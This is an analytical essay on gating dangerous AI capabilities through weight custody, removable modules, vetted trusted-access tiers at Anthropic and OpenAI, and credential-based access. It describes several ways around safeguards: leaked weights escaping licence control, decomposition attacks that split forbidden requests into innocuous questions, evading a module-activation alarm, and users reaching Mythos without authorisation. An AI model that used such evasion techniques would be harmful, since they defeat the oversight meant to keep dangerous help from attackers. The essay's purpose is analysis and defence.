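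The Mistral leak came from inside an organisation that the company had chosen, and the LLaMA leak presumably did too. Even when an institution has been vetted, any one of its many members can leak the weights. But two cases aren't enough to estimate a leak rate, because selective releases that don't leak don't make the news. Neither company seems to have treated its model as dangerous. Mensch said Mistral had distributed the leaked model "quite openly", and a developer would presumably guard a virology module more closely.

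After a leak, a company can end the recipient's licence and ask websites to remove the file. Neither step disables a copy on a private disk, which runs without contacting anyone. Unlike cancelling an account, ending a licence only makes further use unlawful, and the company has to find the user before it can enforce the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's published models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

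People also modify the copies. Within days of the Mistral leak, someone had converted the compressed model back into an uncompressed format and posted it too. Toh and Jain argue that safety tests on an original model provide little evidence about modified versions, which anyone can alter and share without retesting.

The same problem arises if a developer learns, say, a year after release that its virology module is far more dangerous than the tests suggested. It can only ask people who have downloaded the weights to stop using the module, whereas a host could switch it off for every customer the same day.

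### One module leaks

A developer might publish the core for everyone and reserve the modules for approved customers. This gives the public a free model and laboratories a better one, but it also makes the modules much more tempting to steal.

Roland and colleagues trained in a number format that takes two bytes per weight, so the file for one module of their 800-million-parameter model is small:

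49.2 million weights × 2 bytes = 98.4 million bytes, or about 98 MB

The core takes up about 1.6 GB, but everyone already has it. The missing virology would fit in a file about the size of a short video, which could be sent in seconds to anyone with the core. They wouldn't need to retrain anything or collect scarce text, so all the protection described for ablated releases would disappear. They would also get the version the developer had trained properly.

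Modules grow with the model. At 5 billion parameters, each one has 351.3 million weights, or about 703 MB, which is 7% of the model's nominal size. At the same proportion, a module for a trillion-parameter model would take up about 140 GB. Somebody might notice a transfer of that size, though the file would still fit on a portable drive. The proportion is also a design choice, and Roland and colleagues made the modules an eighth as large relative to the model for their test with missing labels.

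A leaked module should work only with the core it trained alongside, because it takes that core's internal numbers as its input. This limits the harm from a leak if the core is secret, but if the core is public, a single leak affects every downloaded copy, even if it happens years later. The developer can end the danger by destroying its own copies of the modules when it retires the model, unless someone has already taken one.

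The developer could publish a core that doesn't fit the secret modules by training a second core separately, but that requires the second training run that GRAM is supposed to make unnecessary. Training the public core further after splitting it off might also make the modules fit less well, though nobody has tested how much.

### Can a provider keep control of a copy?

Özcan and colleagues propose verified downloads as an alternative to simply making models open or closed. Only credentialed researchers could download advanced models that are too risky to publish but clearly useful to science. Their examples are two biomedical databases, the American dbGaP and UK Biobank, which check researchers' identities and hold them to security standards.

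UK Biobank has since had a serious breach, which its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes. From 2012, approved researchers downloaded volunteers' health data, with names and addresses removed, and signed an agreement to delete it when their project ended. UK Biobank introduced an online platform in 2020 and made it the default in 2024. In April 2026 it learned that somebody was offering volunteers' data on a Chinese marketplace. It found three listings and traced them to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, people who were not registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

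These exports came from the online platform, not from the old downloads, so they are not a direct test of what Özcan and colleagues propose. The platform restricted downloads of participants' data but didn't check the files that researchers exported as results. UK Biobank has closed the platform until such checks are in place.

The committee also wants researchers to delete the older downloads from their own systems as far as possible and confirm that they have done so, with audits of some researchers. Until now, UK Biobank has largely had to trust researchers to follow the agreement. UK Biobank, which Özcan and colleagues offered as an example to follow, has thus spent several years moving away from downloads. Its system did support a great deal of good research in the meantime, and that might be a reasonable trade-off for a moderately risky model.

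Giving the weights to vetted recipients is harder to defend for a dangerous module, because the risk adds up across recipients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 laboratories receive the virology module and each has a 1% chance of leaking it each year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in five years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Yet each laboratory would have a 95% chance of not leaking it over that period, and could honestly call its security good. Vetting can lower each laboratory's annual risk, but that risk would have to fall to about 0.1% to bring the five-year total below 10%.

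Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model without getting the raw weights. This keeps copies from accumulating, but it is a form of hosted access, so somebody else still controls whether the module is on.

Watermarking hides a mark in a copy so that its owner can recognise it later. The leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, and Mensch knew within days that a customer's employee had leaked it, although the news reports don't establish that he learned this from the watermark. A mark unique to each recipient might well discourage a university or company with a reputation to lose, but it can't remove a copy already in circulation. Mensch responded publicly on Hugging Face by suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the file was still online when VentureBeat reported the story. Özcan and colleagues accept that people can get around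 current tracing methods, and a master copy stolen from the provider might not carry a recipient's mark.

They also mention encrypting the weights so that only someone with the key can modify the model. Encryption protects the weights if the file reaches the wrong person on its way to a laboratory. But if an approved customer has the key, a dishonest employee can decrypt and copy the weights.

Secure hardware is the strongest reply, because it tries to let customers use the weights without having a readable copy. The provider would install a sealed machine on the customer's premises and send it the encrypted weights. A protected chip in the machine would receive the key only after proving to the provider that it was running approved software. That software, not the customer, would set m. If the keys expired every month, the provider could revoke access by not issuing the next one. The hospital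 group could keep its patient records in the building without being able to turn on the nuclear physics module.

The drawback is that the chip has to withstand attacks by its own user. The customer has the machine on site and can use all the time and equipment available to it, and one successful attack gives it a permanent copy. The provider would also see less of what the customer does unless the machine reported back, which such customers often want to avoid. This might be acceptable for a virology laboratory that already works under tight physical security. With many customers, the chance of a leak seems to add up much as it does with verified downloads, though the annual risk is smaller.

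### Custody makes a gatekeeper

The switch works only if someone keeps the full weights, or the keys to them, away from everyone else. Only this custodian can turn a module on, so every laboratory that needs the module has to go through the custodian. A developer that adopts GRAM purely as a security measure may then have to decide who can use its model for virology.

Anthropic is already the gatekeeper for Mythos, although classifiers rather than modules separate it from the public version. The gatekeeper need not be the developer, and it could apply rules that somebody else wrote. But if it gave up control of the switch, it could no longer keep the dangerous modules off. Once the full weights were published, nobody could refuse access to anyone, whether a vaccine laboratory or an anonymous user.

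This arrangement also has drawbacks for approved customers. Their unpublished research passes through the provider's servers, and the provider can change or withdraw the model mid-project. The letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law criticised Meta for letting LLaMA spread, but it also warned that centralising AI capabilities could stifle competition and entrench the largest technology firms.

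The custodian can also prevent harm only until someone else publishes an equally capable model with the virology left in, which an attacker could use instead. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that downloadable models are six to twelve months behind closed ones. A refusal that was reasonable in January may therefore do nothing by December except delay an honest laboratory, so the custodian would need to revisit its refusals as other models catch up.

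## How do providers decide today who gets the less restricted version?

Anthropic and OpenAI offer less restricted versions of their models to security professionals they have vetted, and both publish rules on who qualifies. These trusted-access programmes work by relaxing safeguards, since no commercial model is known to have modules that could be switched on. For approved customers, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block less, and OpenAI makes its ordinary models refuse less often. For some customers, OpenAI also runs separate models that it has fine-tuned for security work.

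According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cyber work because it is dual-use. Security teams therefore need such programmes. A penetration tester, who attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points, can do little of the job with the public models. But ordinary programming tasks such as reviewing code or patching known flaws need no special approval.

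### From chosen partners to open applications

Anthropic began by choosing the customers itself. In early April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. According to CyberScoop, they included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Google, which develops competing models.

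On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new members ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems, or maintained software that governments and other organisations rely on.

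This criterion measures how much is at stake, not how trustworthy the partner is. A water company can serve millions of people and still be careless with its passwords. Anthropic also made each new partner meet its security requirements before getting access, but the announcement doesn't list them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations. Outsiders therefore could not check whether those organisations met the criterion.

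Choosing partners one at a time suits a small emergency programme better than a permanent one. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even if the total were only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 or so members would be about 0.1% of it.

Anthropic already had a second scheme, the original Cyber Verification Program, which took applications and gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, but not on Mythos. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Glasswing members move into the tier with the fewest restrictions, as Reuters reports in *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026).

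OpenAI used both approaches from the beginning. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which checked individuals' identities automatically and gave a limited set of organisations more permissive models. In April it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work than GPT-5.4 and can examine compiled software for flaws without the source code. Participants included US Bank and the security firms SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI also gave the model to government evaluators in the United States and Britain so they could test its capabilities and safeguards. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a successor. The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak.

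In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate more over time. Two months later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that AI companies were helping to decide who gets to defend themselves. Defenders, who had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, now also competed on access to models.

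An automatic identity check involves little judgement about who deserves access, but OpenAI uses it mainly for the lower level of access. OpenAI still reviews each organisation for the most permissive models.

### What Anthropic's three tiers allow

The tiers differ mainly in how much attacking a customer may do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page that sets out the current rules, describes them as follows:

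- **Defense Access** covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Organisations and individuals can apply, and there is no default limit on the number of users.
- **Red Team Access** adds authorised penetration testing and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply, and each may have up to 75 users. (A red team is a group that plays the attacker in order to test a defence.)
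- **Specialized Access** is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Only organisations can apply, and each may have up to 25 users.

Anthropic reserves Specialized Access, its top tier, for teams that test critical systems by attacking them. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an electricity company, and Anthropic expects most such companies to use Defense Access. In every tier, it prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, and physical damage, as well as any request that states a malicious purpose.

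Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage offensive cyber operations, to test how much the tiers differ in practice. Todd reports the results in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the first prompt every time with the public safeguards on, and blocked 46 of 50 trials with Defense Access. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

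On this test, nearly all of the protection disappears between Defense Access and Red Team Access. A customer wrongly given Defense Access would still have trouble getting help with a long attack, but one wrongly given Red Team Access would get as much help as the model can give. Todd reports that Anthropic still blocks some actions under Red Team Access, such as deploying ransomware in real time, but the test apparently did not reach those limits.

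A single cybersecurity module would have to be on for all three tiers, so a provider using modules would still need classifiers to tell the tiers apart. Modules are better suited to separating one domain from another. Approval for cybersecurity leaves the biology safeguards in place, so a customer who needs access in both domains has to apply twice.

### What an applicant has to prove

Applicants first verify their identity. An individual needs a passport, driving licence or other physical photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also provides its legal name, address and business registration number. One of its account administrators submits a single application for the whole organisation, describing its security work and how it will use Claude.

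Anthropic then asks about the applicant's own security, because a thief who takes over an approved account gets the less restricted model without being vetted. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, so a password alone can't open an account. The organisation must also replace its API keys, the codes that let programs send requests to the model, at least every seven days. A stolen key would therefore work for a week at most.

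From 15 December 2026, Defense customers will also have to use phishing-resistant authentication and stop using long-lived keys altogether.

Red Team Access requires phishing-resistant authentication, company email accounts, devices that the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on (which lets an organisation manage all its staff's logins in one place) and malware protection on managed devices.

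Organisations mostly attest that they have these controls. Anthropic can check a few for itself. On Claude Console, its platform for developers, a workspace with the wrong settings stays inactive, and a Red Team workspace must have API keys turned off. Anthropic can't check in the same way whether a firm ran its background checks.

For Red Team Access, applicants also have to show that they do offensive security work and do it competently. What counts as proof depends on the applicant:

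- **A penetration-testing firm** needs one item in its own name. This can be a testing accreditation such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an association of incident response teams), authority to assign numbers in the CVE catalogue of known software flaws, or a recent credit in that catalogue for finding one.
- **A smaller testing firm without any of these** needs four things: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a document from real client work in the past 12 months.
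- **A company's in-house red team** needs proof of the company's security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It also names the team and its lead, confirms that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and gives one sign of the team's skill.
- **A government red team** provides the same details about the team, its authorisation and its skill, but doesn't need to prove that it has a security programme.

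Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without relying on the applicant, such as an entry in a public register or on the issuer's website. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence has to match the applicant's, which prevents a new company from using an established firm's accreditation. Meeting all the conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

The amount of evidence required varies surprisingly between firms. A firm with one recent CVE credit doesn't have to meet a minimum age, hold certificates or submit a document from client work. A firm must do all three if it has no CVE credit, accreditation, FIRST membership or authority to assign CVE numbers. A credit shows real skill and a willingness to report a flaw, but a provider may learn less about a firm from one reported flaw than from a year of satisfied clients.

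An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it has authority to test critical systems, and must list the activities it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. The help page doesn't specify how they divide the work or whether the government can veto an applicant that Anthropic would admit.

### After the application

Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. An applicant for a higher tier who qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues. A refused applicant keeps access to the public models and can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

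An approved Red Team customer can give access only to people on the team named in its application. The limit is 75 people, including every administrator of the organisation's account, even those who do no testing. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies. A bank with thousands of developers therefore has to limit Red Team Access to one department. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most of a security team and neither type of access for people outside security work.

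Approval also comes with monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and staff can review the flags. Some organisations are already exempt from data retention and can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will automatically monitor data that stays in the customer's own storage.

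Monitoring requirements restrict where customers can use the programme. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, doesn't yet support human review of the flags, so only organisations with an exemption can use the programme there. Anthropic allows Defense Access and Red Team Access, but not Specialized Access, through coding tools and other third-party products that offer Claude.

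A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs another approval. The normal approval covers only internal use, meaning work on the organisation's own systems and independent research into other people's flaws. Anthropic reviews each client service or product separately:

- In a **managed service**, the firm's staff use Claude and check the results. The client receives a finished report and never sees the model's raw output.
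- In a **constrained product**, clients use software built on Claude for defensive work, but can't direct the model themselves.
- An **unconstrained product** would let clients write their own prompts. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for these.

Without this rule, an approved firm could resell access to customers Anthropic had never vetted. Firms that serve clients without approval can be removed from the programme.

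The same distinction lets some defenders benefit from Mythos without being vetted themselves. Since August, Anthropic has been working with security companies to build Mythos into the tools they already sell, where it runs in the background as it does in Claude Security. Only the company that builds the tool needs approval.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time and at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Customers can also lose access without doing anything wrong. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls on it.

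### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI divides Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, secure code review and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. OpenAI limits both to authorised work on systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test.

OpenAI's tiers differ in which models they cover as well as which tasks. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue customers face the same safeguards as the public, and only Red reduces them. A customer whose work is purely defensive therefore has to choose between fewer refusals and the newest models, unless its organisation also has Red. By contrast, Anthropic gives even Defense customers access to Mythos and uses classifiers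 to limit what they can do with it.

Red customers can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, one of OpenAI's models adapted for security work. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval, which in effect gives Daybreak a third tier. OpenAI first verifies the organisation's security setup. Requests through the API must also come from an internet address on an approved list, so a stolen key alone would not be enough to use the model from somewhere else.

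Individuals aged 18 or over, businesses and governments can apply to Daybreak. OpenAI may ask them about their organisation, their security capabilities, the work they plan to do and the account they will use. It names four factors in its decisions:

- identity and trust verification
- risk considerations
- the intended use
- the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem

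An applicant can prepare for an identity check, but it's hard to know what would satisfy the other factors. "Risk considerations" could include almost anything. The last factor presumably favours applicants whose work helps many people, such as maintainers of popular open-source software. It is also hard to reconcile with the company's promise of objective criteria, because somebody has to judge how much an applicant contributes. Anthropic also keeps the final decision on Red Team Access, but applicants can at least learn from its lists which documents to collect.

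Individuals can't apply for Red. OpenAI has made exceptions for a few, but it offers no way to request one. It also warns that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to either tier. A bank that spends millions on OpenAI's models still has to pass the review, though the rule doesn't prevent reviewers from considering an existing relationship.

Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular people or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's programming tool, a user must then also switch it on before making a request. It is off by default, so a tester writing an email or fixing an ordinary bug keeps the standard safeguards. Some safeguards remain even with Red, and approval does not by itself exempt a customer from data retention.

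### Access for biology

Anthropic opened its most capable models to security teams months before it opened them to biologists. In late August 2026, it was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, because Claude Fable blocked their professional work. It was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, and had enrolled the first participants. When it released the 5.1 models in September, Anthropic expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. Researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

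The vaccine laboratory from the earlier example can therefore apply to the programme, but the August announcement listed no tiers, evidence requirements or review times.

The same announcement offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions under a clear eligibility rule. The applicant had to be a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, or hold an equivalent position at an academic or nonprofit research institution. Once verified, the investigator could add other members of the laboratory. These subscriptions did not relax any safeguards, so Anthropic could have confirmed that someone ran a university virology laboratory and still have blocked their questions about virology on Fable.

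Reviewers in biology also can't rely on the owner's consent, one of the most useful checks in cybersecurity. An attack on a computer system is legitimate if the owner has agreed to it, so Anthropic can ask a red team to confirm that somebody with authority approves each test. Nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a dangerous virus might infect. A reviewer has to assess the project itself and the laboratory's ability to contain what it grows, which probably takes more expertise than confirming consent.

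### The cybersecurity programmes side by side

| | Anthropic: Defense | Anthropic: Red Team | Anthropic: Specialized | OpenAI: Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID; business registration for organisations | Business registration and details of the person applying | Same as Red Team | Identity and trust verification; individuals must be 18 or over |
| Affiliation | None required | An organisation | An organisation with authority to test critical systems | None required for Blue; a business for Red |
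| Competence | Description of security work | Accreditation, CVE credit, certificates or evidence of past work | In-depth review with the US government | Information about security capabilities |
| Need | Description of intended use | Offensive testing as the team's core work | List of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow | Description of intended use |
| Security | Multi-factor authentication; weekly key replacement | Also company devices, network controls and background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection | Administrator turns access on; verified setup for GPT-6 Cyber |
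| Monitoring | Data retention, with some exemptions | Same as Defense | Same as Defense | No automatic exemption from data retention |

Most of these tiers require little evidence of need. Applicants generally have to describe what they want to do, but only Specialized Access requires them to explain why a lower tier isn't enough. For Glasswing, Anthropic instead started with need. It looked for organisations whose software mattered to huge numbers of people, then checked their security.

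### A four-person firm applies to both

Suppose four penetration testers have run their own firm for 14 months. Two of them hold the OSCP, a well-known certificate in offensive security. The firm has a website and a dozen past clients, but no accreditation and no CVE credit. Its next client is a regional hospital that wants the firm to try to break into its network before criminals do.

The work requires Red Team Access at Anthropic. A standard Team subscription qualifies only for Defense Access, so the four-person firm needs a Claude Enterprise or Claude Console account. One of the founders signs in as the account's administrator, verifies the business and describes the work.

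The security requirements are probably more trouble than the form. All four testers use their own laptops, and the firm has never run a background check. It has to move to devices it controls, restrict their outgoing network traffic, adopt phishing-resistant authentication and arrange the background checks. These requirements are reasonable for people who test hospital security, but a large firm would already have a department to handle them.

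The founders have no accreditation or CVE credit, so they use the route for smaller firms. Their company is old enough, its website describes its services, two testers have certificates, and they have a recent report on which they can black out the client's name. The firm meets all four conditions, but it would have failed if one of the two certificate holders had left the month before.

Under Anthropic's targets, the firm should get Defense Access within two days and a decision on Red Team Access in two weeks or more. If Anthropic admits the firm, the testers can attack their own network, develop tools and look for flaws independently. They can't use this access on the hospital's network, because that is client work. For that, they have to register their testing as a managed service, name a security contact and explain what clients receive. The review takes about another week. If they register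 only after getting Red Team Access, they can start on the hospital about three weeks after applying, provided Anthropic meets both targets.

Now suppose that the firm is only ten months old. It no longer qualifies under the rules for smaller firms, and it would still be too young if it applied again after seven days. It could wait two months, or it could find a flaw in some widely used software, report it and get a CVE credit in the firm's name, which would meet the evidence requirement for established firms. It could use Defense Access to help find the flaw, since the rules allow such independent research.

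The four testers could apply to OpenAI individually for Blue, but Blue is not designed for penetration testing and keeps the standard safeguards on the newest models. They need Red, which requires them to apply as a business through an administrator of the firm's account. OpenAI publishes no minimum company age and no list of certificates. The ten-month-old firm may therefore have a better chance than at Anthropic, or a worse one if reviewers think a small company with few clients does little for the wider ecosystem. The founders can't tell in advance, and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak gives no target review time.

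The rules on client work are also harder to apply to this firm. OpenAI lets customers test other people's systems with explicit permission, which the hospital would give. But OpenAI also restricts Daybreak to internal use and bars it from "customer-facing workflows". The firm's own staff are probably allowed to test the hospital's network and write the report, as long as the hospital never uses Daybreak itself. A careful founder would ask OpenAI before starting, or look at the separate Daybreak Partner Program, where OpenAI directs businesses that offer external services.

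If OpenAI approves the firm for Red, the testers can use GPT-5.6 Cyber once the administrator turns on access. They would need another approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

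## Can vetting tell a safe customer from a dangerous one?

The four penetration testers had to show that their firm was real and that they knew how to attack a network. A patient criminal gang could show both. The provider most wants to know what an applicant will do with the model, and no document proves that. Reviewers have to infer it from records such as passports, company registers and exam results.

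The evidence on how well vetting tells safe customers from dangerous ones comes from programmes that relax safeguards, but a provider with removable modules would face the same uncertainty.

### What each check proves

A passport and a live selfie tie an account to a real person. If that person misuses the model, investigators know where to start, and a banned customer can't simply return under an invented name. This deters people who fear getting caught. It does much less against a government's hackers, who may have official protection and could probably get a genuine passport in a false name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including one it links to Russian espionage. Identity checks also won't flag someone planning a first crime, because that person has no record.

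A business registration number shows that a company exists, but not what the company does with its results. Anthropic's cases include commercial spyware vendors, which presumably have offices, registration numbers and paying clients. When the customer is a large employer, approval also covers many people the reviewer never looks at.

Certificates show that an applicant has skill, but dishonest applicants need skill too. One attacker in Anthropic's report, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker had a better record of responsible disclosure than many honest researchers. Anthropic lets applicants to its Cyber Verification Program link to their bug bounty profiles as evidence.

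A statement of need is the easiest thing for a customer to invent, although a reviewer can check parts of it, such as whether a hospital hired the testers. In biology, even a truthful statement may not show that a customer is safe. Anthropic's report also covers biological research, and WDBO, an American radio station, quoted the company as saying that such work could help develop vaccines but "could also be used to make the pathogen more dangerous". A written statement is still useful because the provider can later compare it with what the customer asks the model.

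Security controls protect the account from thieves but reveal nothing about the customer's own plans, and a disciplined criminal organisation could meet them honestly.

The five checks are less powerful in combination than they look, because an attacker who passes one is more likely to pass the others. A dishonest employee of a real penetration-testing firm passes all five, with a real name, employer and certificates, a plausible need and a secure laptop. If each check caught half of all attackers, only one in 32 would pass all five if the checks were independent. Because they aren't, more would pass, and a sixth check of the same kind would hardly help.

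### A credential for each kind of knowledge

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how a provider could make a model's answers depend on such checks. Wybitul helped introduce gradient routing, and Roland and colleagues cite the proposal in arguing for access control.

Wybitul begins with a question: "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" Both a vaccine designer and someone trying to alter a virus to escape the immune system need the answer. A model would probably refuse to explain how to make a virus evade immunity, but an attacker can get around this with a decomposition attack, which splits the forbidden request into ordinary-looking questions like Wybitul's. Any explanation a user gives in the chat could be false, so Wybitul wants the provider to get information about the user from elsewhere.

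The system would work in four steps:

1. The provider and experts in the field sort sensitive knowledge into content categories, by subject and risk.
2. They choose a credential for each category. In Wybitul's example, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model is answering, the system works out whether the answer falls into a restricted category.
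4. If the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and explains which one is needed. If it is unsure of the category, it can answer but keep a more detailed log.

The categories can be much narrower than a GRAM module. Wybitul divides work with a dangerous pathogen into obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and using specialised equipment. Experts would rate how often each part serves harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent because it lists both controlled chemicals and their ingredients.

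Wybitul describes several ways to carry out the third step, the most unusual of which uses expert modules. The model's virology knowledge sits in one module, which the model itself activates when a question calls for it. A separate program detects the activation, checks the user's permissions and blocks the answer if the user isn't authorized to access virology. An attacker might find a wording that keeps the module inactive to avoid the alarm, but the model would then answer without its virology knowledge. GRAM has no such alarm, because the provider decides in advance which modules are on. Wybitul calls the design "entirely theoretical". GRAM has since shown that a module can hold a domain's knowledge, but nobody is known to have tested one as an alarm.

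#### How many people would notice?

Wybitul estimated the inconvenience by imagining a badly designed system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens. He used the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of a million anonymised Claude conversations grouped by topic, and added up the topics whose descriptions contained fragments such as "bacteria", "viral" and "immune", leaving out those with fragments such as "nutri" and "agric". These topics made up 0.85% of the total. A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%. For comparison, Wybitul cites a set of Anthropic classifiers that wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries.

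The search could have counted too many conversations or too few. The fragment "neuro" matches neuroscience unrelated to pathogens, while a virology question filed under homework help would be missed. The data came from free and Pro accounts, so it omits laboratories that use Claude through the API. Although 0.85% is a small share of all conversations, it could include nearly everything a virologist asks. That virologist would have to be verified to use the model for work at all, though possibly only once.

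Wybitul admits several other limits. Some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs, so no category could separate the harmful from the harmless. Classifiers will make mistakes. Linking people's legal identities to their questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Some countries have no equivalent of the required certificates, so Wybitul suggests approving their researchers manually in the meantime.

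The central argument is that access controls can be a strict improvement wherever a provider now refuses everyone, because legitimate users gain an option and lose nothing. Wybitul adds that safety need not suffer, because the provider can make the requirements strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. This safety claim is the weak point, because an attacker who obtains a biosafety certificate could gain access that a blanket refusal would have denied, and the certificate shows only that its holder can handle pathogens responsibly, not that they will.

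### Rare attackers among many applicants

Even an accurate check makes many mistakes when almost everyone it examines is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for a virology module and 10 of them are malicious. The provider can choose between two checks:

| | Looser check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants stopped | 90% | 99% |
| Legitimate applicants refused | 5%, or about 500 | 20%, or about 2,000 |
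| Malicious applicants admitted, on average | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of admitting at least one | 65% | 10% |
| Malicious share of everyone refused | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The chances of admitting at least one attacker are calculated on the assumption that the check catches or misses each attacker independently. For the looser check, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

With either check, more than 98% of the people refused are innocent. A refusal is so weak as evidence that someone is dangerous that a provider sharing its list of refused applicants with other companies would mostly cast suspicion on honest people.

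The stricter check refuses about 1,500 more legitimate applicants and admits 0.9 fewer attackers, or about 1,665 extra refusals for each extra attacker stopped. If each wrongful refusal costs $10,000 in lost work, the stricter check is worthwhile when an admitted attacker would do more than about $17 million of harm on average. Many thefts of customer data probably do less harm than that.

The balance could be very different for virology. Suppose only one admitted attacker in 10,000 would succeed in starting an epidemic, but the epidemic would cost $1 trillion. The average harm per admitted attacker is $100 million, so the stricter check is clearly better, even though nearly all the attackers it stops would have failed. It would still leave a 10% chance of admitting an attacker. If the harm were large enough, neither check would be good enough and the provider shouldn't take open applications.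 Choosing 50 laboratories from a population with the same proportion of attackers would include only 0.05 attackers on average, even before any check.

This reasoning can justify refusing almost anyone, so the inputs matter. Nobody can measure a one-in-10,000 chance of starting an epidemic, and using one in a million instead would reverse the result. A refusal might also cost far more than $10,000. If one of the 2,000 refused applicants would have developed a vaccine in time for the next epidemic, the stricter check could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

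Real checks are also harder to assess than hypothetical ones. A provider hears from honest applicants it has refused, but an attacker it has admitted has good reason to stay quiet. The provider could estimate its detection rate by submitting fake applications, much as companies test staff with fake phishing emails. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have published a detection rate.

The attackers who get through will also tend to be the most capable. A check that stops nine out of ten attackers may remove the nine who couldn't forge a client report, and so reduce the danger by much less than 90%. The example also assumes that everyone applies only once. Anthropic lets refused applicants apply again after seven days, and an attacker with a 10% chance each time would have a 52% chance of getting in within seven attempts if the attempts were independent. In practice they wouldn't be, since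 an identity check helps reviewers recognise a returning applicant.

### Misuse after approval

Even if the provider judges every applicant correctly, the model can still reach people it didn't approve. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents it had seen.

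*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where to find the model online, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks.

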